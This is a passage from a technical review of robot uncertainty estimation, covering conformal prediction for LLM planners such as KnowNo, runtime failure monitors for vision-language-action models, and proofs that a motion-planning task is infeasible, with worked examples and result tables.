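| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | | 62% | 51% | none |

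Robots using KnowNo asked for help less often than those using Simple Set for the same planning success rate, but the food-sorting robot still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials. In simulation, with 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the 85% target overall.

When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, the new model was biased towards options D and E. The plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have needed help with 86% of the tasks. The researchers did not run these plans on the real robot.

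In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. This does not contradict the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the text describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out any step the planner proposes, and that the person always answers correctly. KnowNo can therefore control how often the planner picks a wrong step, but its guarantee does not cover physical failures such as the gripper dropping the bowl.

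### From correct plans to completed tasks

Some later work keeps KnowNo's basic method and tries to make the robot ask fewer questions or to apply the method elsewhere. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, guide a language model to consider its uncertainty while it plans, and report fewer unnecessary questions with the same kind of guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *CPNav* (2026) applies prediction sets to the movements that a vision-language model chooses while a robot searches for an object.

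*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its system draws ten possible movements from a trained policy, and a world model predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes and chooses among them, with "none of the above" included as an option. If one acceptable movement remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to demonstrate the correction, then learns from it.

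A person might say "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" without saying which hand is dominant. The model tends to be overconfident about ambiguous instructions like this, so the system first has it list the possible meanings and estimate how likely each one is. With these adjusted probabilities, Yuan and colleagues report coverage that met their target of at least 85% in simulation and on two tasks with a real arm. They used 80 calibration examples and 40 test examples per task. With 40 tests, the measured coverage could easily be off by five or six percentage points.

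Under an 85% guarantee in this system, the robot also succeeds when it correctly recognises that the policy cannot insert the block, so it may complete fewer than 85% of its tasks unaided. The guarantee also requires the descriptions to match what the movements would do, so an error in the world model can invalidate it.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a limit on failed tasks. It uses a related method called risk control, which does not produce sets of answers. The robot runs a VLA that looks up recorded demonstrations of similar situations. A small network predicts how far the VLA's next movement will differ from an expert's. The robot acts if the predicted difference is below a threshold; otherwise, the expert supplies the movement.

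To choose the threshold, the researchers run the robot on the calibration tasks with many candidate values and count the failures for each. A candidate passes if a robot whose true failure rate was at the limit would be unlikely to fail so few times. Suppose the limit is 20%, there are 100 calibration tasks, and the researchers accept a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold. If they test only one candidate, it passes with 13 failures or fewer. Testing ten gives a bad candidate more chances to pass by luck, so each must have nine failures or fewer. The robot then uses the passing threshold at which it needs the least help.

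This guarantee covers bad grasps and other execution errors, because any failed task counts as an error. Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on four groups of simulated tasks, and the robot reached its target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, it succeeded in 78.9% of attempts, just below the target of 80%. But the targets were modest, and as low as 35% for one VLA on long tasks.

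The robot also needed a lot of help from the expert, which was another trained policy rather than a person and could answer at any step. With π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the expert made 49% of the decisions on average, and success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. The same amount of help at random moments raised success only to 65.5%, so the predictor did identify moments when help was useful.

### A 90% average can hide a 14% group

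Suppose 95% of a household's requests are ordinary ones and the right action is in the set for 94% of them. The other 5% come from a visiting relative with unusual preferences, and the set contains the right action for only 14% of those. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%

The robot meets its guaranteed error rate on average, but it misunderstands the relative most of the time. If the model assigns high confidence to the wrong action, the robot may take that action without asking.

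KnowNo produced a possible example of this. Someone asked the robot to put a soda "in the drawer", although the kitchen had a top and a middle drawer. The prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot did not ask which one to use. The person did want the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. For someone who always meant the middle drawer, the robot's error rate would be much higher than the guaranteed rate.

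Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups beforehand and can tell which one a new request belongs to, but this takes more data. If the relative's requests make up 5% of the calibration set, a set of 400 contains only about 20 of them. To limit this group's error rate to 1%, engineers would need at least 99 such requests, or about 2,000 requests in total. Even then, the robot could get the relative's requests for hot drinks wrong more often than the rest. Splitting the groups further would eventually leave too few examples in each.

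*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses this approach for a system that rewrites a VLA's instructions, which sometimes makes the VLA perform worse. Its threshold comes only from calibration examples in which rewriting made performance worse, so it controls how often the system rewrites instructions it should have left alone, however rare those instructions are.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer normally has only one. With 19 examples and a 90% target, about 42% of calibration sets give a threshold with true coverage below 90%, and about 8% give one with coverage below 80%. Ren and colleagues address this with 400 examples and a stricter threshold. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage, they have to aim for roughly 89%.

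### New homes, new users and new behaviour

Calibration examples from one kitchen may not be exchangeable with requests in another, which might have more glass bowls or soda in a different drawer. Even in the same kitchen, a robot's measurements change over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, cautions that successive measurements are correlated and that sensor drift and worn hardware shift the data. Its guarantees therefore do not strictly hold once the robot is in use.

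The robot's own behaviour can also shift its inputs, and *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that this affects conformal prediction too. Even an improvement to the policy can therefore invalidate the calibration. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after their robot learns from corrections. Liu and colleagues recalibrate on a fresh set of tasks each time the robot adds corrections to its stored demonstrations, because the new demonstrations change what the VLA does even though its weights stay the same.

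A small change in the distribution weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which is not about robots, proves that coverage falls by at most *ρ*, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If 5% of a household's requests are of a completely new kind and the rest are as before, *ρ* is at most 0.05, so a 90% guarantee becomes at least 85%. If nearly all the requests are new, *ρ* is close to 1 and no guarantee remains.

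Some large changes are harmless. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that, for its method, the loss of coverage depends only on changes in the states where the policy makes errors. Starting a robot farther from the obstacles, for example, may barely change those states.

### What weighted and adaptive versions assume

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that are more common in the new setting than in the calibration data. Suppose 10% of the calibration requests came after dark, but 40% do in the new home. Each night-time example gets a weight of 40/10 = 4, and each daytime example gets 60/90, or about 0.67. The method sets the threshold using these weights instead of counting every example equally.

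This weighting corrects for a covariate shift, where only the inputs change. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) credits the idea to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, and describes a 2021 version for label shift by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Weighting by time of day cannot help if the new owner uses the same words to mean a different drawer. It also cannot help with a kind of request that never occurred in the calibration set, since there is no example to weight.

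Engineers must also know how much more common each input has become. That is easy to work out for day and night but very hard for camera images, which can differ in countless ways. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the practical use of conformal prediction under distribution shift has been held back because such quantities are hard to calculate.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no description of the change. It adjusts the error setting after each result:

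*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errorₜ)

Here errorₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls the size of the adjustment. With a target *α* of 0.1 and a *γ* of 0.02, a miss lowers the setting by 0.018, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.002. The setting therefore stays level when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the intended 90% hit rate.

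The adjustment requires someone to tell the robot what the right answer was, even when it acted without asking. It also comes only after errors, and the guarantee covers the average error rate over a long period. A robot moved to a new house could break several glasses before its sets became large enough, then still meet the guarantee by asking unnecessary questions for months.

A third option is to prepare for any change up to a stated size. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how robust versions of conformal prediction do this by enlarging the prediction sets. To keep 90% coverage when the total variation distance may reach 0.05, engineers can calibrate for 95%. If it may reach 0.1, they would have to calibrate for 100%, and the prediction sets would include every possible answer. They also have to choose the limit before they know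 how different the next home will be.

### Error bounds for failure predictors

Instead of choosing among actions, a network can predict whether the robot's policy is about to fail. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, train such networks with a limit on their error rate. The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which estimates how well a network's performance in its training environments will carry over to new ones from the same distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of training environments,

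true error ≤ training error + √((*D* + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

*N* is the number of training environments, and *D* measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting version chosen without using those environments. More precisely, the theory covers a range of similar predictors, and the robot draws one of them at random. If *D* is 40 and *δ* is 0.01, the margin is five percentage points with 10,000 environments and about half that with 40,000.

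Farid and colleagues contrast this with conformal prediction, which needs less data but guarantees an error rate only on average over training sets. In a simple simulated problem, conformal predictors met a 5% error target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. KnowNo addresses this objection with a stricter threshold. Both approaches depend on the new environments resembling the old ones, and PAC-Bayes theory makes the stronger assumption that the environments are independent draws from one distribution.

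Rare failures are a problem for these bounds too. Farid and colleagues describe a simple case in which at least 87.5% of the training runs succeed. The predictor with the lowest total error then never predicts a failure, however much data it has. They therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, so that engineers can give missed failures more weight.

In a test of the method, a drone had to stop before hitting an obstacle. When the visible obstacles hid others behind them, the bound on the predictor's error was 15.4%, and its error in simulation was 12.5%. In 15 real flights, the predictor made two mistakes, both false alarms, and correctly predicted nine crashes.

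Farid and colleagues also had a robot arm grasp real mugs after training the policy and the predictor in simulation. For a policy of medium skill, the bound was 13.0%, but the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%. With so few trials, the excess may be due to chance. They also mention differences between simulation and reality, which the bound does not cover because it was derived only from simulated environments.

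## How well can monitors predict that a robot will fail?

A runtime monitor watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. In tests with vision-language-action models (VLAs), the best monitors reach a balanced accuracy of roughly 70% to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts that raise an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't, so guessing gives 50%. Monitors usually do worse on tasks missing from their own training data. Many alarms come only after the robot has made its mistake, and when failures are rare, most alarms are false.

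### What a monitor can measure

Suppose a vision-language-action model (VLA) is controlling a robot that is putting a mug in a cupboard. About every half second, the VLA takes in new images and outputs a short sequence of movements. A monitor can pass the VLA's internal features to a small second network that outputs a failure score. Training this network requires examples of failed attempts, so developers have to let a robot fail at tasks like this one.

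Other signals don't require examples of failure. A monitor can compare several movements that the policy might make next and raise an alarm if they differ too much. It can measure how unusual the current images are compared with those from successful attempts. It can also use a vision-language model to check the images for progress on the task.

Each of these signals misses some failures. A policy that always carries the mug to the wrong shelf shows no disagreement, and a mug slippery with washing-up liquid looks ordinary. Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when the arm could pass the kettle on either side.

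### Monitoring without examples of failure

Sentinel, from 2024, combined two of these signals. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one part, STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent. A policy often replans before it has finished carrying out its last plan, so successive plans overlap. If one plan takes the mug to the left of the kettle and the next takes it to the right, the overlapping parts differ and STAC's inconsistency score rises. A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by waiting in front of a closed door, so Sentinel also has a vision-language model judge the robot's progress.

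*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that nobody can list every way a robot might fail, and introduces a monitor called FAIL-Detect. One of its scores, logpZO, learns how common different image features are in successful attempts and flags unusual ones. Among FAIL-Detect's candidate scores, the best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation, and the best detection times were on average shorter than a successful attempt. These averages use only the best results, so they are probably optimistic.

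### Learning from failed attempts

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from a VLA's internal features in both successful and failed attempts. The paper found that these features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks, so the monitor was trained on some tasks and tested on others. The policies were π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, an earlier open-source VLA.

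Training such a monitor requires deciding how to label each moment of a failed attempt. If a robot grasps a mug perfectly and then drops it, the grasp was not a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises SAFE for labelling every moment of a failed attempt as "failure". The paper's monitor, Hide-and-Seek, is also trained only on whether each attempt succeeded, but it has to learn which moments mattered to the outcome.

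Its training pairs a failed attempt with a successful one and compares their highest scores. The penalty is

max(0, *m* − highest failed score + highest successful score)

where *m* is the gap that the researchers want between the two. With π0 they set *m* to 1. If the failed attempt peaks at 0.6 and the successful one at 0.4, the penalty is 0.8, and training pushes the peaks apart. A second penalty finds the point in the failed attempt where the score rises fastest and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

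Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with 12 other methods. The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks that the monitors were not trained on. For SAFE, it shows the better of two versions.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks (LIBERO-10) | 83.4% | 77.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89.2% | 80.1% | 68.1% | 49.0% |
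| π0.5, simulated tasks (VLABench) | 71.3% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% | 66.0% | |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.7% | |

The researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm thresholds, allowing false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts. Some monitors were much less accurate on new tasks. With the cubes, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell from 99.2% on familiar tasks to 79.7% on new ones. On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek's fell from 85.6% to 71.3%, while a much simpler method that compares features with their nearest neighbours reached 70.4% on the new tasks.

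The results for the older methods need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues gave logpZO examples of failure, although it was designed to work without them, and it still did worse than SAFE in four of the five tests. Sentinel's designers developed STAC for a different kind of policy and paired it with a vision-language model, so STAC's low scores here do not show how well the full Sentinel system would do.

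In a separate test, Park and colleagues had a vision-language model look at the images so far and judge at each step whether the robot was failing. Its balanced accuracy was 71.2% and it took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with 84.3% and a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. The whole attempt counted as failed after a single judgement of "failure", which probably led to many false alarms. Querying the model less often and waiting for several judgements of failure might work better, but the robot would react later.

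### Alarms that come in time

Balanced accuracy gives a monitor full credit for an alarm even if it comes after the robot has failed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only alarms up to the moment of failure, defined as when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone would have to step in. Gemini, a vision-language model, marked these moments on video, so the timing depends on how accurately it marked them.

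Their monitor, VLA-TuG, also uses internal features, but it learns only from the part of each failed attempt before the failure. The researchers reasoned that training on later moments would teach it to recognise a mug that has already dropped rather than one about to slip. They tested it on π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a newer version of the humanoid model GR00T N1.

The next table shows the percentage of failures that each monitor caught in time, averaged over all thresholds with false-alarm rates between 0% and 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% or less. The table again uses the better version of SAFE.

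| Tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 39.9% |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T | 70.5% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 67.0% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
| LIBERO-X, a new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

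VLA-TuG beat SAFE by the most when the robot had to use a skill missing from the monitor's training, such as pushing a button. But on new tasks it caught fewer than half of the failures in time. On the real robot it did only slightly better than random alarms. That test used just eight tasks, with one held out at a time.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee limits on false alarms and on late or missed alarms. Depending on the target, their method found no suitable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs. In the remaining runs, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in only 40% to 86% of them. An existing conformal method always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of runs.

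VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On the real robot's new tasks, its predictions were only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common kind.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a home robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts. If its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts, it will raise 45 real alarms and 95 false ones. Only 32% of the alarms will be real, and the monitor will miss five failures.

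Podolinsky and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If *r* is the failure rate, *d* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If the same robot failed in 500 of the 1,000 attempts, the same monitor would raise 450 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be real. Many published tests have failure rates closer to this one. In Park and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed in 49% of attempts, and π0.5 failed in about 60% of attempts on VLABench. If a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same as robots become more reliable, a smaller share of its alarms will be real. At a 5% failure rate, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.7% for half of its alarms to be real.

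Podolinsky and colleagues use their two limits to calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real, which ranges from 58% to 71%. This minimum also depends on how often the robot fails, so an engineer would have to recalculate it for a robot in a real home.

### Disagreement between two policies

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare two policies with different weights. Many recent VLAs generate movements by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a sequence of movements. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the next change. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) measures how much the two policies' velocities differ along the way:

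*D* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*/(1 − *s*) ‖*v*₁(*x*ₛ) − *v*₂(*x*ₛ)‖²

Here *N* is the number of steps, *s* runs from 0 at the random start towards 1 at the finished movement, and *x*ₛ is the partly formed movement. Both policies evaluate the same *x*ₛ. Because of the weight *s*/(1 − *s*), a difference at *s* = 0.9 counts 81 times as much as an equal one at *s* = 0.1. The researchers average *D* over several random starts and over which policy generates *x*ₛ. They prove that, for ideal velocities, the continuous version of this formula equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

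Comparing velocities is different from comparing finished movements. Suppose both policies have learned that the arm can pass the kettle on the left or the right with equal probability. Two randomly generated movements may go opposite ways, but the policies' velocities match, so *D* is close to zero. *D* grows when the training data did not determine what the policies should do and they learned different answers.

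Training two large policies from scratch would be too expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. The two copies could therefore share mistakes from the original training, which VFD would not detect.

The researchers set thresholds using 10 to 20 successful attempts per task and no failed ones. VFD's balanced accuracy was 79% on LIBERO-Plus, 73% on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, and 64% on a simple simulated pushing task. Its average was 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. The two differed mainly in false alarms. VFD raised none in 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% for logpZO, because logpZO often reacted to harmless changes in the scene.

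If both averages cover the same attempts, VFD caught about 63% of failures. For the robot that fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, it would raise about 32 real alarms and 180 false ones.

Running the second policy also added 89 milliseconds to each decision on the real robot, so decisions took 1.5 times as long as with one policy. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but decisions took 2.5 times as long as with one. A faster version, which made small random changes to one policy's weights, added 29 milliseconds and reached 68%.

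### Perturbing a single policy

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) relies entirely on such random changes. Lee and Har compared the movements of π0.5 with those of four altered copies, using the same random start for all five. They tested this on 6,000 simulated attempts in which they changed the positions of objects, the surroundings, or the objects' colours, textures and sizes.

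In one example, π0.5 picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. The copies' disagreement crossed the alarm threshold before this mistake. On average, the method had an AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 76%. It raised its correct alarms 56% of the way through an attempt, but failed attempts often continue long after the mistake, so this timing does not show how many alarms came in time.

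Results also varied with the type of change. When the researchers moved objects in one group of tasks, the AUROC was only 0.640. Detectors of unusual images varied even more. One of them, RND, ranged from 0.968 in its best group to 0.542 in its worst. But RND was the best method on a real arm that had learned to move a green cup and now had to move a black one. Its balanced accuracy over 50 attempts was 91%, compared with 83% for Lee and Har's method. In this test, which had one task and one obvious change, an unusual image was a good sign that the robot would fail.

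Lee and Har used failed attempts to choose how strongly to alter the weights, although they describe their method as training-free and it doesn't learn from failures directly. On the real arm, they used 20 successful attempts and ten failures with the green cup. The AUROC was 0.750 at the best strength and 0.400, worse than guessing, at three times that strength. An engineer without any failures would need another way to find the right strength.

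### Distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues use only one policy, SmolVLA, and leave its weights unchanged. Their kernel-variance heads are the Gaussian processes described earlier, which compare the robot's current situation with its training demonstrations. One head uses features from the part of the policy that processes images and text, and another uses features from the part that generates movements.

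The researchers compared these heads with VFD on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks with several steps each. In one test, they checked whether the robot failed most often on the tasks with the highest uncertainty.

Römer and colleagues also tested using uncertainty to choose new demonstrations, with a procedure they call SAVE. In each round, a program scores the uncertainty of many possible starting situations and draws a few tasks at random, favouring those with high average uncertainty. It then requests a demonstration from the most uncertain start in each of these tasks, and the policy trains on these demonstrations. On a real arm that stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, 150 demonstrations chosen with VFD led to an average success rate of 47%, compared with 39% for the best of the other selection methods.

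In the last test, the robot handed its most uncertain situations to a stronger policy trained on more tasks. A score of 0 means the choice of situations was no better than random, and 1 means it was as good as a choice made with hindsight.

| | VFD | Head on images and text | Head on movements | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failures | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
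| Success after 75 requested demonstrations | 61.9% | 65.7% | 61.8% | |
| Handover score, all tasks together | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Handover score within each task | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Extra computation per training round | 44 min | 1 min | 12 min | |

With demonstrations chosen at random, success reached 54.7%, so all three scores helped. The heads never selected the same demonstration twice, because a situation's score drops once its demonstration is added. VFD sometimes did, so only about 69 of its 75 selections were new demonstrations. Keller and colleagues ran the experiment with only three random seeds, too few to show that either approach is better at choosing.

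The difference in computing time is clearer. Over 15 rounds, the head on images and text took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor, while VFD took about 15 hours, including the initial training of the second policy. SmolVLA is small, so the gap should be wider with a larger VLA.

### Knowing the task but not the attempt

The last column of the table uses the number of demonstrations of each task in the training data instead of a measure of uncertainty, and a task with fewer demonstrations counts as more uncertain. This count worked at least as well as VFD and both heads for ranking tasks and for deciding what to hand over.

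Keller and colleagues trace this to the design of the usual LIBERO-10 test. At the start, the policy has trained on three of the ten tasks. It succeeds in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always fails at the other seven. Any score that separates the three familiar tasks from the rest therefore appears to predict failure very well. At this stage, the demonstration count had a linear correlation of 0.997 with success.

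A household robot also needs to predict which attempts at a familiar task will fail. To test such predictions, the researchers ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting situations per task and compared attempts at the same task. After ten rounds of new demonstrations, the AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.61 for the head on movements, 0.57 for the head on images and text, and 0.55 for VFD, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

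The scores are low partly because there was little to predict. The starting situations within a task are very similar, and about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts at the same start. Even when the researchers used the observed result of one attempt to decide whether to hand over the others, the score within each task was only 0.27. The usual test therefore cannot show whether VFD or the heads would fail where situations differ more.

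The same problem could affect other monitors whenever researchers pool tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a robot fails in 90 of 100 attempts at folding a towel and in 10 of 100 attempts at moving a mug. A monitor that raises an alarm every time the robot folds a towel, and never when it moves a mug, has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it cannot predict which attempts at moving a mug will fail.

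Keller and colleagues recommend that researchers report the demonstration count for comparison, give separate results within each task, and repeat attempts to measure the effect of chance. Recognising poorly covered tasks is still useful, because nobody can count the demonstrations of a task the robot has never been trained on.

### Changing one input at a time

Keller and colleagues changed the policy's inputs in controlled ways to create differences that a score could detect. For example, they dimmed the lights, reworded the instruction or blacked out the image from the robot's wrist camera. The policy in this test had trained on all ten tasks. A stronger policy had also practised with these kinds of change, and it succeeded in 50% of attempts with the wrist camera blacked out, while the ordinary policy never succeeded.

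The scores now worked much better within each task. The handover score was 0.46 for the head on movements and 0.40 for both VFD and the head on images and text. The AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.75 and 0.79.

Separate heads can also show which input is unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing changed starting situations from unchanged ones. The first four heads each use a single input, before the VLA combines it with the others.

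| Change | Main camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Arm position | Head on movements | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main camera turned by 6° and shifted by 4 cm | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
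| Instruction from another task, with its objects missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If only the wrist-camera head reacts, someone could check that camera first. A score for the whole policy can easily miss the error in the gripper's position, but the head for the arm's position detects it every time. In the last row, the instruction and the scene are each familiar but their combination is new, so a monitor needs features that combine the two.

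Unfamiliar inputs did not always lead to failure. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score without reducing success. Among the changes that the head on movements detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others led to complete failure. Handing over to the stronger policy also did not help when that policy had the same difficulty, as it did when the main camera had moved.

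These results come from one small VLA in simulation, and the stronger policy had been trained on the same kinds of change used in the test. Keller and colleagues also introduced changes while the robot was moving, and both whole-policy heads and VFD detected them with average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.80. But the researchers scored only the 50 steps after each change, so the test does not show whether an alarm would come before the failure or how often false alarms would occur during a whole task.

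## Does an explicit model help a robot know its limits?

Most monitors output a score without a reason, but a planner that uses an explicit model can sometimes supply the reason. If an arm is too short to reach the back of a shelf, the planner can establish this before the arm moves and without examples of the arm failing. However, it cannot detect a limit that depends on something the model leaves out, such as washing-up liquid on a mug.

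### When a planner finds no plan

Suppose a planner finds no path for an arm to reach a mug behind a kettle. There may be no path, or the planner may have stopped before finding one. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) defines a complete motion planner as one that either computes a collision-free path or concludes that none exists. Planners for robot arms are usually not complete. They sample many combinations of joint angles and connect the ones that avoid collisions. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024) explains that many of these planners will find a path if one exists and they run for long enough, but they cannot guarantee that there is no path.

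The difference affects what the robot should do next. More computing time may help if the planner stopped too early, but if the kettle blocks every path, the robot has to move the kettle.

A program can prove that no path exists by showing that obstacles separate the start from the goal in the space of joint angles. Each point in this space is one combination of angles, and some combinations would make the arm hit something. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, look for a closed wall of these colliding combinations. Their program draws a straight line from start to goal. If there is no path, this line must cross the wall, so the program traces the boundary of the obstacles outwards from the crossings in small steps. It then draws one ray from the start and another from the goal, and counts how often each crosses the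 boundary. An odd count means that the wall encloses the point where the ray starts.

The program also records which object the arm would touch at each point on the boundary, so it can report that the kettle and the cupboard door are in the way. This helps a task planner choose what to move. If the robot removes the reported objects and repeats the check, a path eventually opens, though the robot may move more objects than necessary.

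In simulation, the program took 2.6 to 6.8 seconds in five scenes with four-jointed robots, and 82 to 261 seconds in three scenes with five-jointed robots. It ran out of memory with six joints, and TiPToP's Franka arm has seven.

The result also depends on the size of the steps. If they are too large, the program can treat a narrow gap as closed and rule out a possible movement, as happened in one of the researchers' demonstrations. The researchers believed all eight test scenes were impossible because an ordinary planner had found no path in 30 minutes, so the tests do not measure how often the program would wrongly rule out a possible movement. Each proof also covers only one set of joint angles for the goal, but an arm can usually grasp a mug in many ways.

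### Preconditions and missing information

Proving that a task is impossible is easier at the level of facts, because a planner with a finite list of facts can in principle try every combination. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of picking up a book, which might require the book to be on the table, the robot to be near it and the gripper to be empty. If the gripper is holding a plate, the planner can add a step to put it down. But if the book is in a locked cabinet and no action in the planner's model unlocks it, the planner can establish that the robot lacks a necessary skill.

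These checks require the robot to know whether a precondition holds. In 2013, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez published a method of task and motion planning over beliefs, which are probabilities for the possible states of the world. A precondition can then require the robot to be sure enough of something. If the robot is not sure enough, the planner searches for an action that would provide the information.

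Suppose a robot has to find a mug, and its detector finds a visible mug 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The table shows how the probabilities change if the robot keeps finding nothing.

| | Left cupboard | Right cupboard | Not in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After looking once in each cupboard | 18% | 11% | 71% |
| After looking twice in each cupboard | 2% | 1% | 96% |

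If the robot has to be 95% sure before it reports the mug missing, it must look twice, which makes it 96% sure. That figure assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. A detector that misses a glass mug once may well miss it again from the same position, and then 96% is too high.

In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) tested EAFG, a system that looks before it acts but does not use explicit probabilities. A vision-language model proposes places to inspect, such as the fridge, and a planner works out how to open them. The vision-language model then examines the new images and decides whether to start the task, search further or halt. If the planner later cannot carry out a step, the system returns to searching and gives the vision-language model details such as the collisions the planner found.

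The researchers asked a simulated robot to make chicken soup. They compared EAFG with an existing system, VLM-TAMP, and with a version of it prompted to explore and to halt if the task was impossible. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Instruction and measure | Vision-language model | VLM-TAMP | VLM-TAMP with new prompt | EAFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup with salt and pepper: completed | GPT-5.5 | 70% | 65% | 80% |
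| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Soup, no seasoning mentioned: completed with salt and pepper | GPT-5.5 | 15% | 55% | 95% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 5% | 35% |
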